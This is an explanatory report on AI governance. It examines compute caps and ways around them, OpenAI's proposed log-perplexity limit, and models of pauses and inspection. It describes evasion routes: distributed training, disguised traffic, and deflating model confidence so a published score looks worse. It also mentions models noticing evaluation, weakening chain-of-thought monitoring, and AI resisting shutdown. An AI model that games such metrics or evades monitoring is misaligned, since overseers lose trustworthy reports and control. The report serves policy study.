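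The long forecasts deserve less trust than the short ones because they assume a constant rate of algorithmic progress, which *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) gives reasons to doubt. The paper starts from an earlier estimate that methods improved 22,000-fold in ten years, or about 2.7-fold a year. At a small scale (10¹⁶ FLOP), the gain over the decade could be only 20-fold, less than the 32-fold improvement expected from hardware. At 2023 compute levels, 72 percent of the measured gain (on a logarithmic scale) came from a single change, the switch from an older network design to the Transformer, which language models now use.

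Progress of that kind comes in jumps, so a cap might hold for years and then lose much of its effect when one paper appears. Given the finding about small scales, gains may be weaker in the small runs that escape monitoring. This is only limited reassurance, because even 10²² FLOP is a million times more than 10¹⁶.

The source of the improvement is also unclear. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that changing some statistical assumptions could shift the estimates by nearly a factor of ten, and that most of the gain may come from better data rather than better algorithms. If so, a ban that covered only research into algorithms would miss the main cause. The draft by Scher and colleagues allows for this, because its list of approved techniques also covers the selection and generation of training data.

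### Whether a cap would slow research

The rates above come from a period when researchers had more compute every year. Inventing new methods takes experiments that use compute, so a cap might also slow the algorithmic progress that makes it less effective. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, tested this idea against the historical record.

He catalogued 36 pre-training innovations that the developers of two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, had used. For each one, he added up the operations in all the experiments reported in the original paper and estimated the speed of the hardware in trillions of operations per second (TFLOP/s). The experiments in the Transformer paper, for example, used 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP in total on a single machine with eight chips.

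Nine of the 36 innovations took almost no computation because the researchers didn't need to train a whole model. Most of these were techniques for doing the same mathematics more efficiently. But several of them needed a lot of hardware for a short time. One method for dividing a model's memory among many chips took a negligible number of operations but required 50,000 TFLOP/s, about as much as 50 H100s provide.

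Barnett then asked how many innovations researchers could still have developed under various caps. His caps are stricter than a limit on single training runs because they restrict all the compute a researcher may use in a given period. Capping total operations at the amount used to train GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, would have ruled out only about half of the innovations, as would capping hardware at eight H100s. He concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that American export controls on chips probably won't slow it much in rival countries either.

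Barnett's figures are even less encouraging when compared with the limits in the agreement he helped to write. None of the 36 papers used as much as 10²⁴ FLOP across all its experiments. The paper that used the most compute, 3.85 × 10²³ FLOP, trained models to predict several pieces of text at once. Twenty-four used less than 10²², the threshold for monitoring. The limit on unmonitored clusters would have had more effect. Barnett found hardware figures for 23 of the innovations, and eight of these used more than 16 H100s' worth of computing power. But seven of the eight were techniques for spreading training over many chips, which matter most for the very large runs that the agreement would ban anyway.

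Some evidence, however, suggests that a compute cap could slow algorithmic research. Excluding innovations that used negligible compute, the operations used per innovation have grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year. If that continues, a typical innovation will take 10²⁴ FLOP and about 1,000 H100s by 2028, and a cap at that level might slow research. Such a cap would still be 10 to 100 times below what developers used to train the leading models of 2025. But the growth shows only that researchers used more compute as they got more. With a fixed amount of compute, they might have run smaller experiments and given up sooner on the bad ones.

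Barnett acknowledges other weaknesses in the count. Papers leave out failed experiments, so the research took more compute than they report. The catalogue leaves out post-training and the private methods of companies such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It also includes only the first paper on each innovation, although confirming that a method works in a large model may take much more compute than inventing it.

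Barnett counts a minor adjustment and a major breakthrough as one innovation each. In Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, a University of Chicago team reviewed the literature, ran some small tests and found that the largest advances had needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. If breakthroughs need the most compute, a cap that blocks half of the innovations could block much more than half of the progress. The two results are compatible if a new idea takes little compute to try but a lot to validate. Researchers under a cap would then have plenty of promising methods but little idea which of them would work at scale. Nobody has tested a strict cap, so its effect on research remains a guess.

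### Ways around the training limit

Besides using better methods, developers can get around a cap on training compute by using more compute at inference, which also raises a model's ability but doesn't count toward the training total. Barnett suggests in a 2026 paper that governments might then have to monitor use as well, though he notes that very heavy use may require large clusters that inspectors already watch. Aguirre's cap on operation would cover inference directly.

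Developers could also make models more capable under a cap by further training existing ones. Open-weight models that have already been released can't be recalled, so Scher and colleagues treat any training of a model that predates the agreement as post-training and limit it to 10²³ FLOP. That is a tenth of the general cap, but it leaves room for real improvement because developers have usually used far less compute for post-training than for pre-training. Inspectors would also have to stop people from dividing one long run into several short ones.

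Someone could also spread the training over many small sites. One cluster of 16 H100s takes two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, but a dozen working together with no loss of efficiency would take about two months, and the chips would cost around $6 million. The draft makes this illegal by treating chips networked for joint work as a single cluster, wherever they are, but violations would be hard to detect. The draft also limits the total memory and connection speed of unmonitored clusters, which makes joint training slower. Barnett suggests that internet providers could look for the traffic from such training, but he admits that a competent group might disguise it. Researchers, including some at leading AI companies, keep publishing better ways to train over slow connections.

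All these routes lead to an ability the cap was meant to prevent, so they shift the risk without removing it. But heavy use costs money every time, and distributed training is awkward to organise, so a cap could still keep out people without much money or skill, even if it did not stop a determined company or state.

### Lowering the cap and restricting research

Defenders of caps have two main replies to algorithmic progress. One is to lower the limit as methods improve. Under the draft agreement, the head of the technical body could change the thresholds at once in an emergency, for up to 30 days, after which the United States and China would have to agree. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest using broad tests of ability to decide when a change is due. If a new model reached a given score with less compute than earlier models had needed, regulators would lower the threshold. (A different approach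 is to cap a measured result of training, such as log-perplexity, a model's average error in predicting text.)

Lowering the cap brings more harmless activity under control. The largest unmonitored cluster would have to shrink along with the cap. To keep pace with algorithmic progress of 3x a year, it would have to fall from 16 H100s to one in about two and a half years. At 6x a year this would take 19 months, and at 60x, eight months. Soon after that, monitoring would have to extend to consumer computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor those and think it would be wrong to try. A lower cap also would not affect models that developers had already trained under the higher one.

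The other response is to slow algorithmic progress by restricting research. Scher and colleagues call such restrictions "normally a bad idea" but see no alternative, because AI abilities will keep growing through better methods if governments limit only compute. Barnett agrees in a 2026 paper that a halt lasting more than a few months would probably need some limits on research. He also classes algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse, since people can't unlearn a published method.

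Enforcement would focus on people, with officials interviewing researchers, tracking where they work and placing auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because few people do the most important work. They estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff and that probably a few hundred people are critical to the most advanced models. But about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and many millions have some technical knowledge of the field. Barnett's catalogue of 36 innovations suggests that this wider group matters, because several of them came from universities and many needed only modest equipment.

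Governments and scientists have restricted research before. In the United States, the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made information about nuclear weapons secret by default, and in 1975 biologists at the Asilomar conference agreed not to carry out certain experiments with recombinant DNA. Neither case closely resembles a ban on better training methods. Nuclear weapons require rare materials as well as knowledge, and the biologists were setting rules for their own laboratories. A ban on training methods would restrict an entire commercial industry, and much of the work it covered would look like ordinary programming.

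Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the whole plan would mean giving up benefits from more advanced AI, ending the American lead, imposing losses on companies and investors, and risking the exposure of secrets to foreign inspectors. A government could also abuse the power to track chips and researchers. They consider such abuse a smaller danger than letting a few people control a superintelligence, but that comparison depends on their view that superintelligence may come soon. Someone who expects it to take decades would have less reason to accept inspections now.

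A cap would also have to cover nearly every country. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. Even if both countries stopped, someone else would probably catch up within a couple of years unless the two enforced the ban worldwide. Because the draft agreement allows chip production to continue, chips could accumulate and speed up development if the agreement collapsed. The draft therefore lets the leading governments limit annual chip production.

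Restrictions on human researchers would be much less effective if AI systems could do the research. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers whether better software alone could cause an intelligence explosion. If it could, hardware limits would no longer prevent very rapid progress. The Chicago team's findings are evidence against this, because automated researchers would also need compute to test their best ideas. But a model able to do such research might need only a few chips to run, so governments would have to monitor its use even on small clusters. For this reason, Barnett wants any halt to begin before developers train such a model.

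## OpenAI's proposal to cap intelligence by perplexity

In November 2026 OpenAI proposed limiting log-perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text, instead of the compute used in training. OpenAI had already suggested in *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) that developers could agree on how fast frontier capability may grow each year, with a new international organisation to back the agreement. Such an agreement needs a measure of capability, and OpenAI now proposes using log-perplexity as that measure.

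### How log-perplexity works

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the start of a text, it assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Testers score a model on a text by taking the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to each token that actually came next, then averaging the results.

Raschka (2026) explains the method in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* using the example sentence "I really like chocolate". The probabilities below are made up to keep the arithmetic simple.

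| Text so far | Correct next token | Probability | Negative natural logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | really | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| I really | like | 0.25 | 1.39 |
| I really like | chocolate | 0.125 | 2.08 |

The average of the last column, 1.39, is the log-perplexity. For a text of N predicted tokens, where pᵢ is the probability of the i-th correct token, the formulas are

L = −(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ and perplexity = e^L.

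Here the perplexity is e^1.39, or 4, which means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1 would have a log-perplexity of 0. Confident mistakes raise the log-perplexity sharply, since a correct token with a probability of only 0.01 adds 4.6 to the sum.

### OpenAI's measurements

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, an essay published by OpenAI on 22 November 2026, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argues that most of an AI system's ability comes from pre-training. He says prompting, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning mainly draw out what the base model can already do. OpenAI has long used log-perplexity to track progress in pre-training. Pachocki accepts that publishing these figures gives competitors a clearer picture of the company's position, but he thinks the need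 for shared safety measures is more urgent.

The test text comes from OpenAI's internal codebase. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* describes it as a fixed snapshot of company code that is held out, meaning that the models do not train on it. Raschka says the scores use natural logarithms, which gives the perplexities in the third column. (In base 2, the perplexities of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 would be 1.99 and 1.88.)

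| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Abilities Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | 2.69 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | 2.48 | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Recent models | Below 0.80 | Below 2.23 | "Transformative" abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| An unnamed model | About 0.76 | 2.14 | Groundbreaking answers to open mathematical problems |
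| Future models | 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | Unknown |

The numbers change little even though ability changes a lot. Between GPT-3.5 and the model at 0.76, the geometric mean probability of the correct token rose from 37 to 47 percent. This may be partly because much of any program is easy to predict, so the average hides larger gains on a few difficult tokens.

Progress became much faster in 2026. Pachocki attributes this mostly to long-term investment in research and compute, and to a lesser extent to automation. But AI has already contributed meaningfully to the design of OpenAI's most recent models.

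### A limit tied to monitoring

Pachocki worries that pre-training research could suddenly speed up. OpenAI staff had tested models on open mathematical problems for more than a year, and when they switched to the model with a score of 0.76, they began to get one solution after another. He thinks an "avalanche" of advances in pre-training is conceivable as soon as 2027, and he doubts that alignment and monitoring research would speed up enough to match it. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes a summary by Boaz Barak of OpenAI, who says that clever ideas lower the score and that models with lower scores are better at coming up with clever ideas.

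To prevent this cycle from moving faster than safety work, Pachocki wants developers to agree on a limit "based on perplexity and other measurements". They would commit not to cross it until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a concrete milestone, and would then set another limit with its own milestone. He also wants shared standards for testing these models and checking their safety cases for flaws before anyone first uses the models.

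His example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which researchers read the reasoning a model writes out while it works on a problem. According to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said chain-of-thought monitoring may become less effective as models do more of their computation without writing it down. Pachocki also expects models to become more aware of when they are being trained or evaluated.

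The length of the delay would therefore depend on safety research. The delay would last six months if a good monitoring method appeared by then, and indefinitely if none appeared, provided that developers kept their word. It would also depend on who decided whether a method was good enough, because every developer waiting at the limit would have a reason to say that it was. Pachocki set neither a first limit nor a date, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*.

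Log-perplexity has a practical advantage over tests of finished systems because a developer can measure it repeatedly during pre-training and stop as the score nears the limit, before post-training has turned the base model into a capable agent. This reduces the danger of discovering an ability only after a system can resist being switched off, provided the limit is above the score at which that ability appears.

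### Limits relative to people

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), chief executive Sam Altman and Brockman called more broadly for limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people. These limits could rise as safety techniques improve and people's own abilities grow. Developers would have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold.

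Altman and Brockman think limits are necessary even for a "perfectly aligned" system, whereas most arguments for making AI less intelligent assume that a system's aims might be bad. Their reason is that something far beyond human understanding may also be beyond human control. Suppose an aligned system managed a country's economy well, but nobody could follow its reasons. People could still give it orders, but they would not know what the orders would do, so in practice the system would be making the decisions.

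Even a perfectly aligned system would leave people in control only as long as it chose to. If people wanted to stay in control, such a system would explain its decisions or leave the important ones to them, so someone could object that the system described above is not perfectly aligned. But a system that did this would still decide which decisions were important and whether people had understood its explanations, and people would have no independent way to check either judgment.

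This argument is hard to reconcile with part of the proposal. If even perfect alignment is not enough to keep people in control, greater confidence in alignment should not be enough to justify raising the limit. Growth in human abilities is a better reason, because it would narrow the gap in understanding. Tools that let people check a system's work would also narrow it, if people could understand the tools.

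Altman and Brockman call perplexity their "closest approximation of model IQ" and want to use it alongside other evaluations. But log-perplexity does not measure intelligence relative to people. A programmer could get a score by guessing the next token in OpenAI's code, but it would reveal little about whether the programmer could supervise a model. For the first threshold, Altman and Brockman avoid this problem by focusing on whether people can still monitor what models do. Setting later limits would require another way to compare people with machines.

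Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that the proposal does not specify the first limit, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. The education writer Stephen Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, called the plan a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. His criticism is fair in that the plan does not bind OpenAI to any limit today. In a post quoted in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman called the plan "a high-level idea" and said that the details would matter a lot.

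OpenAI wants companies to follow the same rules so that cautious ones do not fall behind. Republic World's *I Love Technology but I Love People More* reports that OpenAI made its statement after pausing training of its most capable models in September, and on the same day that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for legislation on AI risk.

### Abilities that do not lower the score

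Log-perplexity reflects only pre-training. Pachocki acknowledges that chain-of-thought reasoning makes models drastically more capable without lowering the score. For this reason, Mowshowitz thinks the measure misses "at least half the picture".

Mowshowitz points out that, in OpenAI's own figures, log-perplexity hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. He concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models, with the larger GPT-4.5 as an exception. If developers had agreed in 2023 to stop slightly below GPT-4's log-perplexity, they could still have made most of that progress. A cap on log-perplexity alone could therefore move effort and risk from pre-training to post-training and inference.

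Pachocki answers that pre-training creates the abilities that other methods draw out. Raschka similarly writes that pre-training gives a model knowledge, post-training lets it access that knowledge, and the surrounding software lets the model apply it. If so, a cap would still limit what those methods could draw out. But nobody knows how much more developers could get from a base model with a fixed score, and progress since GPT-4 suggests that it can be a great deal. A workable limit would therefore also need tests of the finished system, which makes the phrase "and other measurements" in Pachocki's proposal essential.

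Mowshowitz also questions how much the lower log-perplexity explains the breakthrough in mathematics. He accepts Pachocki's account of what happened, but notes that many things about OpenAI's models were improving at once, so the correlation does not establish the cause.

PYMNTS reports another objection: Google DeepMind researchers say a low perplexity score does not prove accuracy. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) presented a mathematical version of this objection in January, ten months before OpenAI's proposal. It shows that, under certain conditions, if a Transformer of the kind used in language models predicts at least one text accurately and confidently, there must be another text on which it has very low perplexity but makes a wrong prediction.

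They also show that choosing the model with lower perplexity can select the less accurate one, because perplexity depends on confidence as well as accuracy. Suppose two models answer ten yes-or-no questions. The cautious model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.6 every time, so it gets all ten right and has a log-perplexity of 0.51. The confident model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.95 on nine questions and 0.4 on the tenth, so it gets one wrong but has a log-perplexity of only 0.14.

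This is a good reason not to rank two similar models by perplexity alone, but it is a weaker objection to a cap. The proof shows that misleading texts exist but not how common they are, and Pachocki relies on a trend across several generations of models.

### Comparing scores between companies

A shared limit requires scores that are comparable across companies. At present they are not, partly because companies use different tokenisers, the programs that split text into tokens. Suppose two models predict a text equally well, and the negative logarithms of their probabilities for the whole text add up to 300 for each. Log-perplexity is that total divided by the number of tokens, so it is 1.0 if the first model's tokeniser splits the text into 300 tokens and 1.2 if the second's splits it into 250. The second model would wrongly look worse.

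In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, suggests reporting bits per byte instead. This measure converts the total from natural logarithms to base 2 and divides it by the length of the text in bytes. Both models in the example would score 300 / (1,000 × ln 2) ≈ 0.43.

Suleyman also showed that a direct comparison is possible under special conditions. Microsoft, which uses the same tokeniser as OpenAI, tested its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's held-out data with OpenAI's permission. It reported a log-perplexity of 0.819, close to that of the base model for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Suleyman called Microsoft's access to the data a special case and said other companies would need different test sets.

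Choosing those test sets would be difficult. If the text is public, it may end up in training data, and models will then score well because they have seen it. If it is private, the company that owns it may not want to share it with rivals. Testing on OpenAI's code might also favour OpenAI's models, if those models have learned from other code written by the same people.

The subject of the test text matters too. Pachocki says that predicting code is a poor measure of the general abilities of GPT-2 and GPT-3 because of their training data. Similarly, a model trained on a lot of biology and little code could stay within a limit based on code while becoming dangerously good at biology, so a shared test would need many kinds of text.

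Even OpenAI's own series may not be consistent. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that OpenAI might not have corrected the graph for a change of tokeniser between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the new tokeniser made longer tokens and OpenAI did not correct for this, later models would look worse than they were, and some of the apparent standstill after GPT-4 would not be real. Mowshowitz also cites the philosopher Toby Ord, who worries that the shape of the graph is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but considers it possible, and adds that OpenAI admits its held-out set is small.

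A small test set measures large differences between models' scores more reliably than small ones. Because every model predicts the same text, an unusually easy passage helps all of them. But a limit might depend on the difference between 0.70 and 0.68, and a slightly different selection of code could shift a score by that much.

Pachocki concedes that differences in data make comparison hard, but he believes companies can find transferable measures once they commit to transparency. Mowshowitz would be content for now to see how the score changes from one model to the next within each company. That would show whether progress was speeding up, but it would not be enough to enforce a common limit.

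A cap would also give companies a reason to make a model look worse than it is, whereas today they try to lower its log-perplexity. A developer could, for example, raise log-perplexity by making all of the model's predictions less confident without changing which token it ranks first. Inspectors with access to the model could detect this by adjusting the confidence themselves, but they could not detect it from a published score alone.

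### Where to put the limit

Pachocki stresses that nobody could tell in advance which abilities would appear at the values in the published series, and Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky making the same point. A regulator in 2023 who knew that a future model would reach 0.76 would not have known that the model would solve open problems in mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70, but he does not know what they will be and says OpenAI may not be testing for them.

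This uncertainty makes any particular limit hard to justify, but it is also a reason to have one. Like a compute cap, a limit on log-perplexity does not depend on testers knowing which dangers to look for, so it could stop development before unfamiliar abilities appeared. The limit would have to be a precaution, perhaps set just below the best score so far.

Equal steps in the score may not represent equal steps in ability. No text is fully predictable, so log-perplexity has a minimum above 0, and Pachocki says that nobody knows where it lies for this data. If the minimum were 0.60, going from 0.76 to 0.69 would remove 44 percent of the error that a better model could still remove, compared with only 19 percent if the minimum were 0.40. Pachocki expects that as models approach the minimum, smaller improvements in the score will bring larger gains in intelligence. Limits set at equal intervals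 could therefore allow increasingly large jumps in ability.

### The case for perplexity over compute

Supporters of using perplexity mostly compare it with training compute. Tenobrus, who works at the evaluation organisation METR but was speaking personally, doubted that perplexity was exactly the right measure for pacing AI development, but considered it much better than compute alone because much of the recent acceleration in AI research seems to come from using compute more efficiently. Ajeya Cotra, also at METR, called it a natural measure to track and base limits on. Mowshowitz quotes both and agrees that the measure is useful despite its faults.

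OpenAI's proposal addresses the main weakness of a compute cap, which permits better models as training methods improve. A cap on log-perplexity would still limit those models, because better predictions lower log-perplexity whether they come from new algorithms, cleaner data or more chips. Governments would therefore have less need to restrict research into better pre-training methods.

However, compute is easier to verify than log-perplexity. Governments would need access to a model to check its log-perplexity, or would have to trust the developer's figures, and a developer that trained in secret would report none. Governments could combine the two limits, using chip controls to detect large training runs and log-perplexity to assess the resulting models.

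Suleyman endorsed OpenAI's "transparency initiative" and promised that Microsoft would share its progress in pre-training, but supporting the publication of scores is not the same as agreeing to a cap. According to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026), neither OpenAI's essay nor TechCrunch's report on it mentions another developer accepting the proposal. Hindustan Times questions whether rivals such as Anthropic, and the developers of open-weight models, would accept a shared cap.

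Mowshowitz wants Anthropic to publish its own scores or explain why the measure is poor. He says the company prefers tests of specific abilities but has not named a concrete alternative. He also acknowledges that Anthropic had recently sold shares to the public, and that securities rules could make it risky to release such figures before its quiet period ended on 14 December.

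## Models and trials of slowing AI development

OpenAI's proposed limit would make developers wait until safety research caught up. Waiting lowers total risk only if something improves in the meantime, such as researchers' ability to control stronger systems. Otherwise the same danger arrives later, and an overhang may make it worse.

### Overhang

The computing power of the largest AI clusters grew by a factor of 2.5 a year from 2019 to 2025. If that growth continues during a pause of t years, developers will end the pause with 2.5ᵗ times as much computing power as they had at the start. They would have about 11 percent more after six weeks and 2.5 times as much after a year. If computing power doubles every six months instead, they would have about 17 percent more after six weeks and four times as much after a year.

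Better methods add to this overhang. If researchers kept improving them threefold a year, which is near the low end of the estimates, a developer that paused for a year would restart with chips and methods together worth 7.5 times the original compute. It could then directly train a model that it would otherwise have reached only after training and testing several weaker ones.

A pause can also slow the growth in chips, and slower growth would mean a smaller overhang. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* notes that better models bring in revenue, attract investors and help a company hire, which leads to more progress. A long pause enforced by law would weaken all of these effects, but a six-week pause at one company would barely change them. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* predicts that growth will slow anyway, because bigger projects take longer to finish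 and investors want to see returns before they pay for the next one.

### A model with one developer

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Li Gan (2026) calculates when delaying AI development is worthwhile. He models one company's progress from the first AI that fully automates software engineering to an AI that beats top human experts at virtually all mental work. The company divides its compute among customers (45 percent at first), research to make its AI more capable (50 percent) and safety research (5 percent). Its compute doubles every six months, and each new AI model speeds up research on the next. At full speed, this progress takes 18 months.

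The catastrophe in the model is an irreversible loss of human control. Its hazard, the chance per month that it happens if it has not happened yet, is

λ = (h + k × v) × e^(−S),

where v is the speed at which capability rises. State hazard, h, comes from having a model of a given capability in operation, and builds up with every month at that level. Step hazard, k, comes from moving up to a stronger model that nobody yet understands, and builds up with every unit of capability gained. S is the stock of safety knowledge. Adding 0.69 to S halves both hazards, for the current model and for all later ones. If the hazards over the whole period add up to H, the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H).

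A company that increases AI capability at half speed spends twice as long at each level, so it faces twice the state hazard but the same step hazard. Without new safety knowledge, slowing down therefore increases the total hazard. A pause stops the step hazard while it lasts, but the state hazard continues because the existing model is still running.

Gan took the main numbers from *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of policy proposals by the forecasting group AI Futures Project. In its worked example, the probability of catastrophe is 75 percent at full speed and about 40 percent if outside assessors limit each company's risk. Gan treated the second case as a 12-month pause at the start and calculated how productive safety research would have to be to produce that result. By this calculation, a month of research at the usual 5 percent share removes 8.3 percent of all later hazard. Gan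 therefore assumed that a year's pause helps, and the model is more informative about timing and about how policies compare.

The hazard that a short pause saves, per month, is

mA − w,

where m is the safety knowledge gained in a month, A is the hazard still ahead and w is the monthly hazard of standing still. At the start this is 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002, or about 0.117. It falls as the company climbs, because the current model becomes more dangerous and less hazard remains for new knowledge to reduce. After month 15.9 a pause does more harm than good. The best time for one is the very beginning, even though three quarters of the danger comes in the last three months.

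The result also depends on how the company uses the freed compute. If it moves its capability research compute into safety research, it learns roughly twice as fast, and a 12-month pause at the start cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 15 percent. If it gives all its compute to customers, it learns at half the usual speed.

Gan tested several policies under ten different assumptions about how safety research works, setting each policy to use a year of delay.

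| Policy | What the company must do | Change in probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Compute floors | Reserve minimum shares of compute for customers and safety research | Down 15 to 71 points |
| Pause with safety research | Stop capability research and give its compute to safety research | Down 21 to 68 points |
| Risk ceiling | Slow down whenever the monthly hazard would exceed a limit | Between up 24 and down 74 points |
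| Research lag | Do research only with models that are some months old | Between up 12 and down 36 points |

The first two policies move compute into safety research early, while the other two mostly slow the final stage of AI capability growth, when every extra month is dangerous.

A regulator might want to promise both a ceiling on monthly risk and a deadline to keep rivals from overtaking. Gan's example allows a hazard of about 5 percent a month across three companies and a delay of at most 12 months. The final model's unprotected state hazard is 57 times that ceiling, so safety research has to halve it almost six times. With all compute devoted to safety, each halving takes 2.9 months and the full reduction takes about 17 months, within the 30 months the deadline allows. If safety research were less than 57 percent as productive as Gan assumed, no policy could meet both limits.

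Gan's own solution takes advantage of overhang by having the company spend a year only on safety research and then follow its original path. Its compute has quadrupled by then, so capability research needs only an eighth of it instead of half, and safety research can use the rest. This keeps both promises if safety research is at least 69 percent as productive as assumed, and at 69 percent it leaves an 8 percent probability of catastrophe. But customers would get nothing for 30 months. Gan assumes that compute grows whatever the company does, but a company with no customers for that long would struggle to pay for it. If the regulator could rule out any productivity below the assumed level, customers would lose only 4.1 percent of five years' services under a milder version with 7.5 months of learning.

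### The assumptions that decide the result

Most of the model's results depend on how much a month of safety research reduces the hazard, which nobody has measured. When Gan set this effect to zero, compute floors raised the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points and the research lag raised it by 16.8. A 12-month pause at the start still lowered it by 4.7 points, because the company had more chips after the pause and spent less time at each of the later, more dangerous levels.

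That last result depends on step hazard being proportional to speed, so that a rapid climb carries the same total step hazard as a slow one. People who worry about overhang instead expect a sudden jump to be worse than the same gain in small steps, because nobody has time to find and fix problems on the way. If they are right, a pause during which nobody learns anything could increase the risk.

An early pause is also less attractive if lessons from today's models don't carry over to stronger ones. In one of Gan's cases, half of all safety knowledge becomes useless as AI capability rises, and safety research becomes three times as productive. The best time to start a pause then moves from the beginning to month 9.2, and the probability of catastrophe with that pause is 27 percent.

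The 75 percent starting figure is also disputed. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher gave 5 to 10 percent. A lower figure would change how much people should be willing to give up for a delay, but not how productive safety research must be to keep the two promises, because he would scale the ceiling down with the hazard.

### Adding a rival country

The first model represents the rival only as a deadline. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) adds a second country that starts six months behind and keeps developing. The follower does some research of its own but gets 81 percent of its initial progress by picking up the leader's methods. If the leader halts, the follower has less and less left to pick up, so it needs 12 months to close the six-month gap.

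If both countries develop AI at full speed, the modelled probability of a catastrophe somewhere is 80 percent. If the leader alone pauses for 12 months to do safety research, the probability falls to 29 percent, and if both do, it falls to 27 percent. These figures assume that the first country to finish can end the danger from the other. With a 24-month joint pause, the probability is 7 percent under that assumption but 79 percent if the follower keeps going until it also finishes, so almost all the benefit of the longer pause depends on the assumption.

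The two-country model also shows risk displacement. A risk ceiling reduces the risk from the leader's own systems from 75 to 65 percent but raises the global risk from 80 to 97 percent. The research lag has the same effect on a smaller scale. Both policies slow the leader late in its capability growth, when the follower can catch up and run equally dangerous systems with less safety knowledge. Compute floors spread the delay over the whole period. With 5 percent of compute for capability research and 25 percent for safety, they reduce the global risk to 41 percent.

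An agreement between the two countries would remove much of this problem if neither cheated. Gan gives each country 2.5 points for a joint pause, 1 for a race and 3.2 for secretly advancing while the other waits. To make cheating unprofitable, inspectors must expect to find at least

m = ln((3.2 − 1) / (2.5 − 1)) / w = 0.383 / w

violations a month while someone is cheating, where w is the number of months in which the other side can still respond. Inspection costs money, and beyond 0.056 a month the countries would rather race. The agreement therefore holds only while w is at least 6.9 months.

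That window shrinks during the pause because the follower keeps accumulating chips, which would let a secret programme catch up faster. Catching up would take 12 months if the programme began at the start of the pause, 8.6 months if it began after a year and 5.7 if it began after two. The agreement stops being worthwhile after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of inspection extends this to 31.8 months, while doubling it prevents any agreement. If the follower had as much compute as the leader, it could catch up in 4.4 months, and no agreement would hold even at the start with the original inspection cost.

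Gan chose the points for illustration, and the dates depend heavily on them. When he used the risks from his own simulation, an agreement was possible only between months 6.1 and 10.4. Before month 6.1, a race would be so dangerous that the leader would rather stay paused than respond to a violation, so its threat to restart would not deter anyone. The qualitative result, that a pause becomes harder to enforce the longer it lasts if chips keep accumulating, is more reliable than the dates. It supports limiting chip production during a pause, which the draft treaty to cap training compute would allow.

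### Moving compute out of capability research

*Pacing* now often means slowing capability research without restricting the rest of a company's business. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary* argues that a cap on the compute companies use for internal research would be better than six-month training pauses or bans on new data centres, which it says have serious drawbacks. Companies could then use the same chips to serve customers, so they would keep their income and fewer chips would sit idle.

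Outsiders would need to know how a company uses its chips, and *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 17 November 2026) describes how they could find out. The company would log every job, recording how many hours it ran, on which type of chip, who started it, and which model and data it used. For customers' jobs, the log would also show whether the results were later used in training.

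Next, the company would convert all chip types to a common unit and sort the jobs, partly with AI and partly by hand. Anything that makes models more capable would count as capability research, even if it also improves safety. This covers experimenting on algorithms, preparing training data, training models, and any internal use of AI for these purposes. Every two weeks or so, the company would publish the shares, its methods, an estimate of its error, and descriptions of perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects that it had not counted as capability research. An independent auditor would check the report.

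In Dean and Larsen's example, a company that is pacing uses 20 percent of its compute for capabilities, instead of 66 percent, and gives 51 percent to customers. If research speed rises with the square root of compute, as Gan assumes, this change would slow research by about 45 percent. But if total compute doubled every six months, capability research would regain its original amount of compute in about ten months, even at 20 percent. A regulator who wanted to keep that amount down would have to keep lowering the share.

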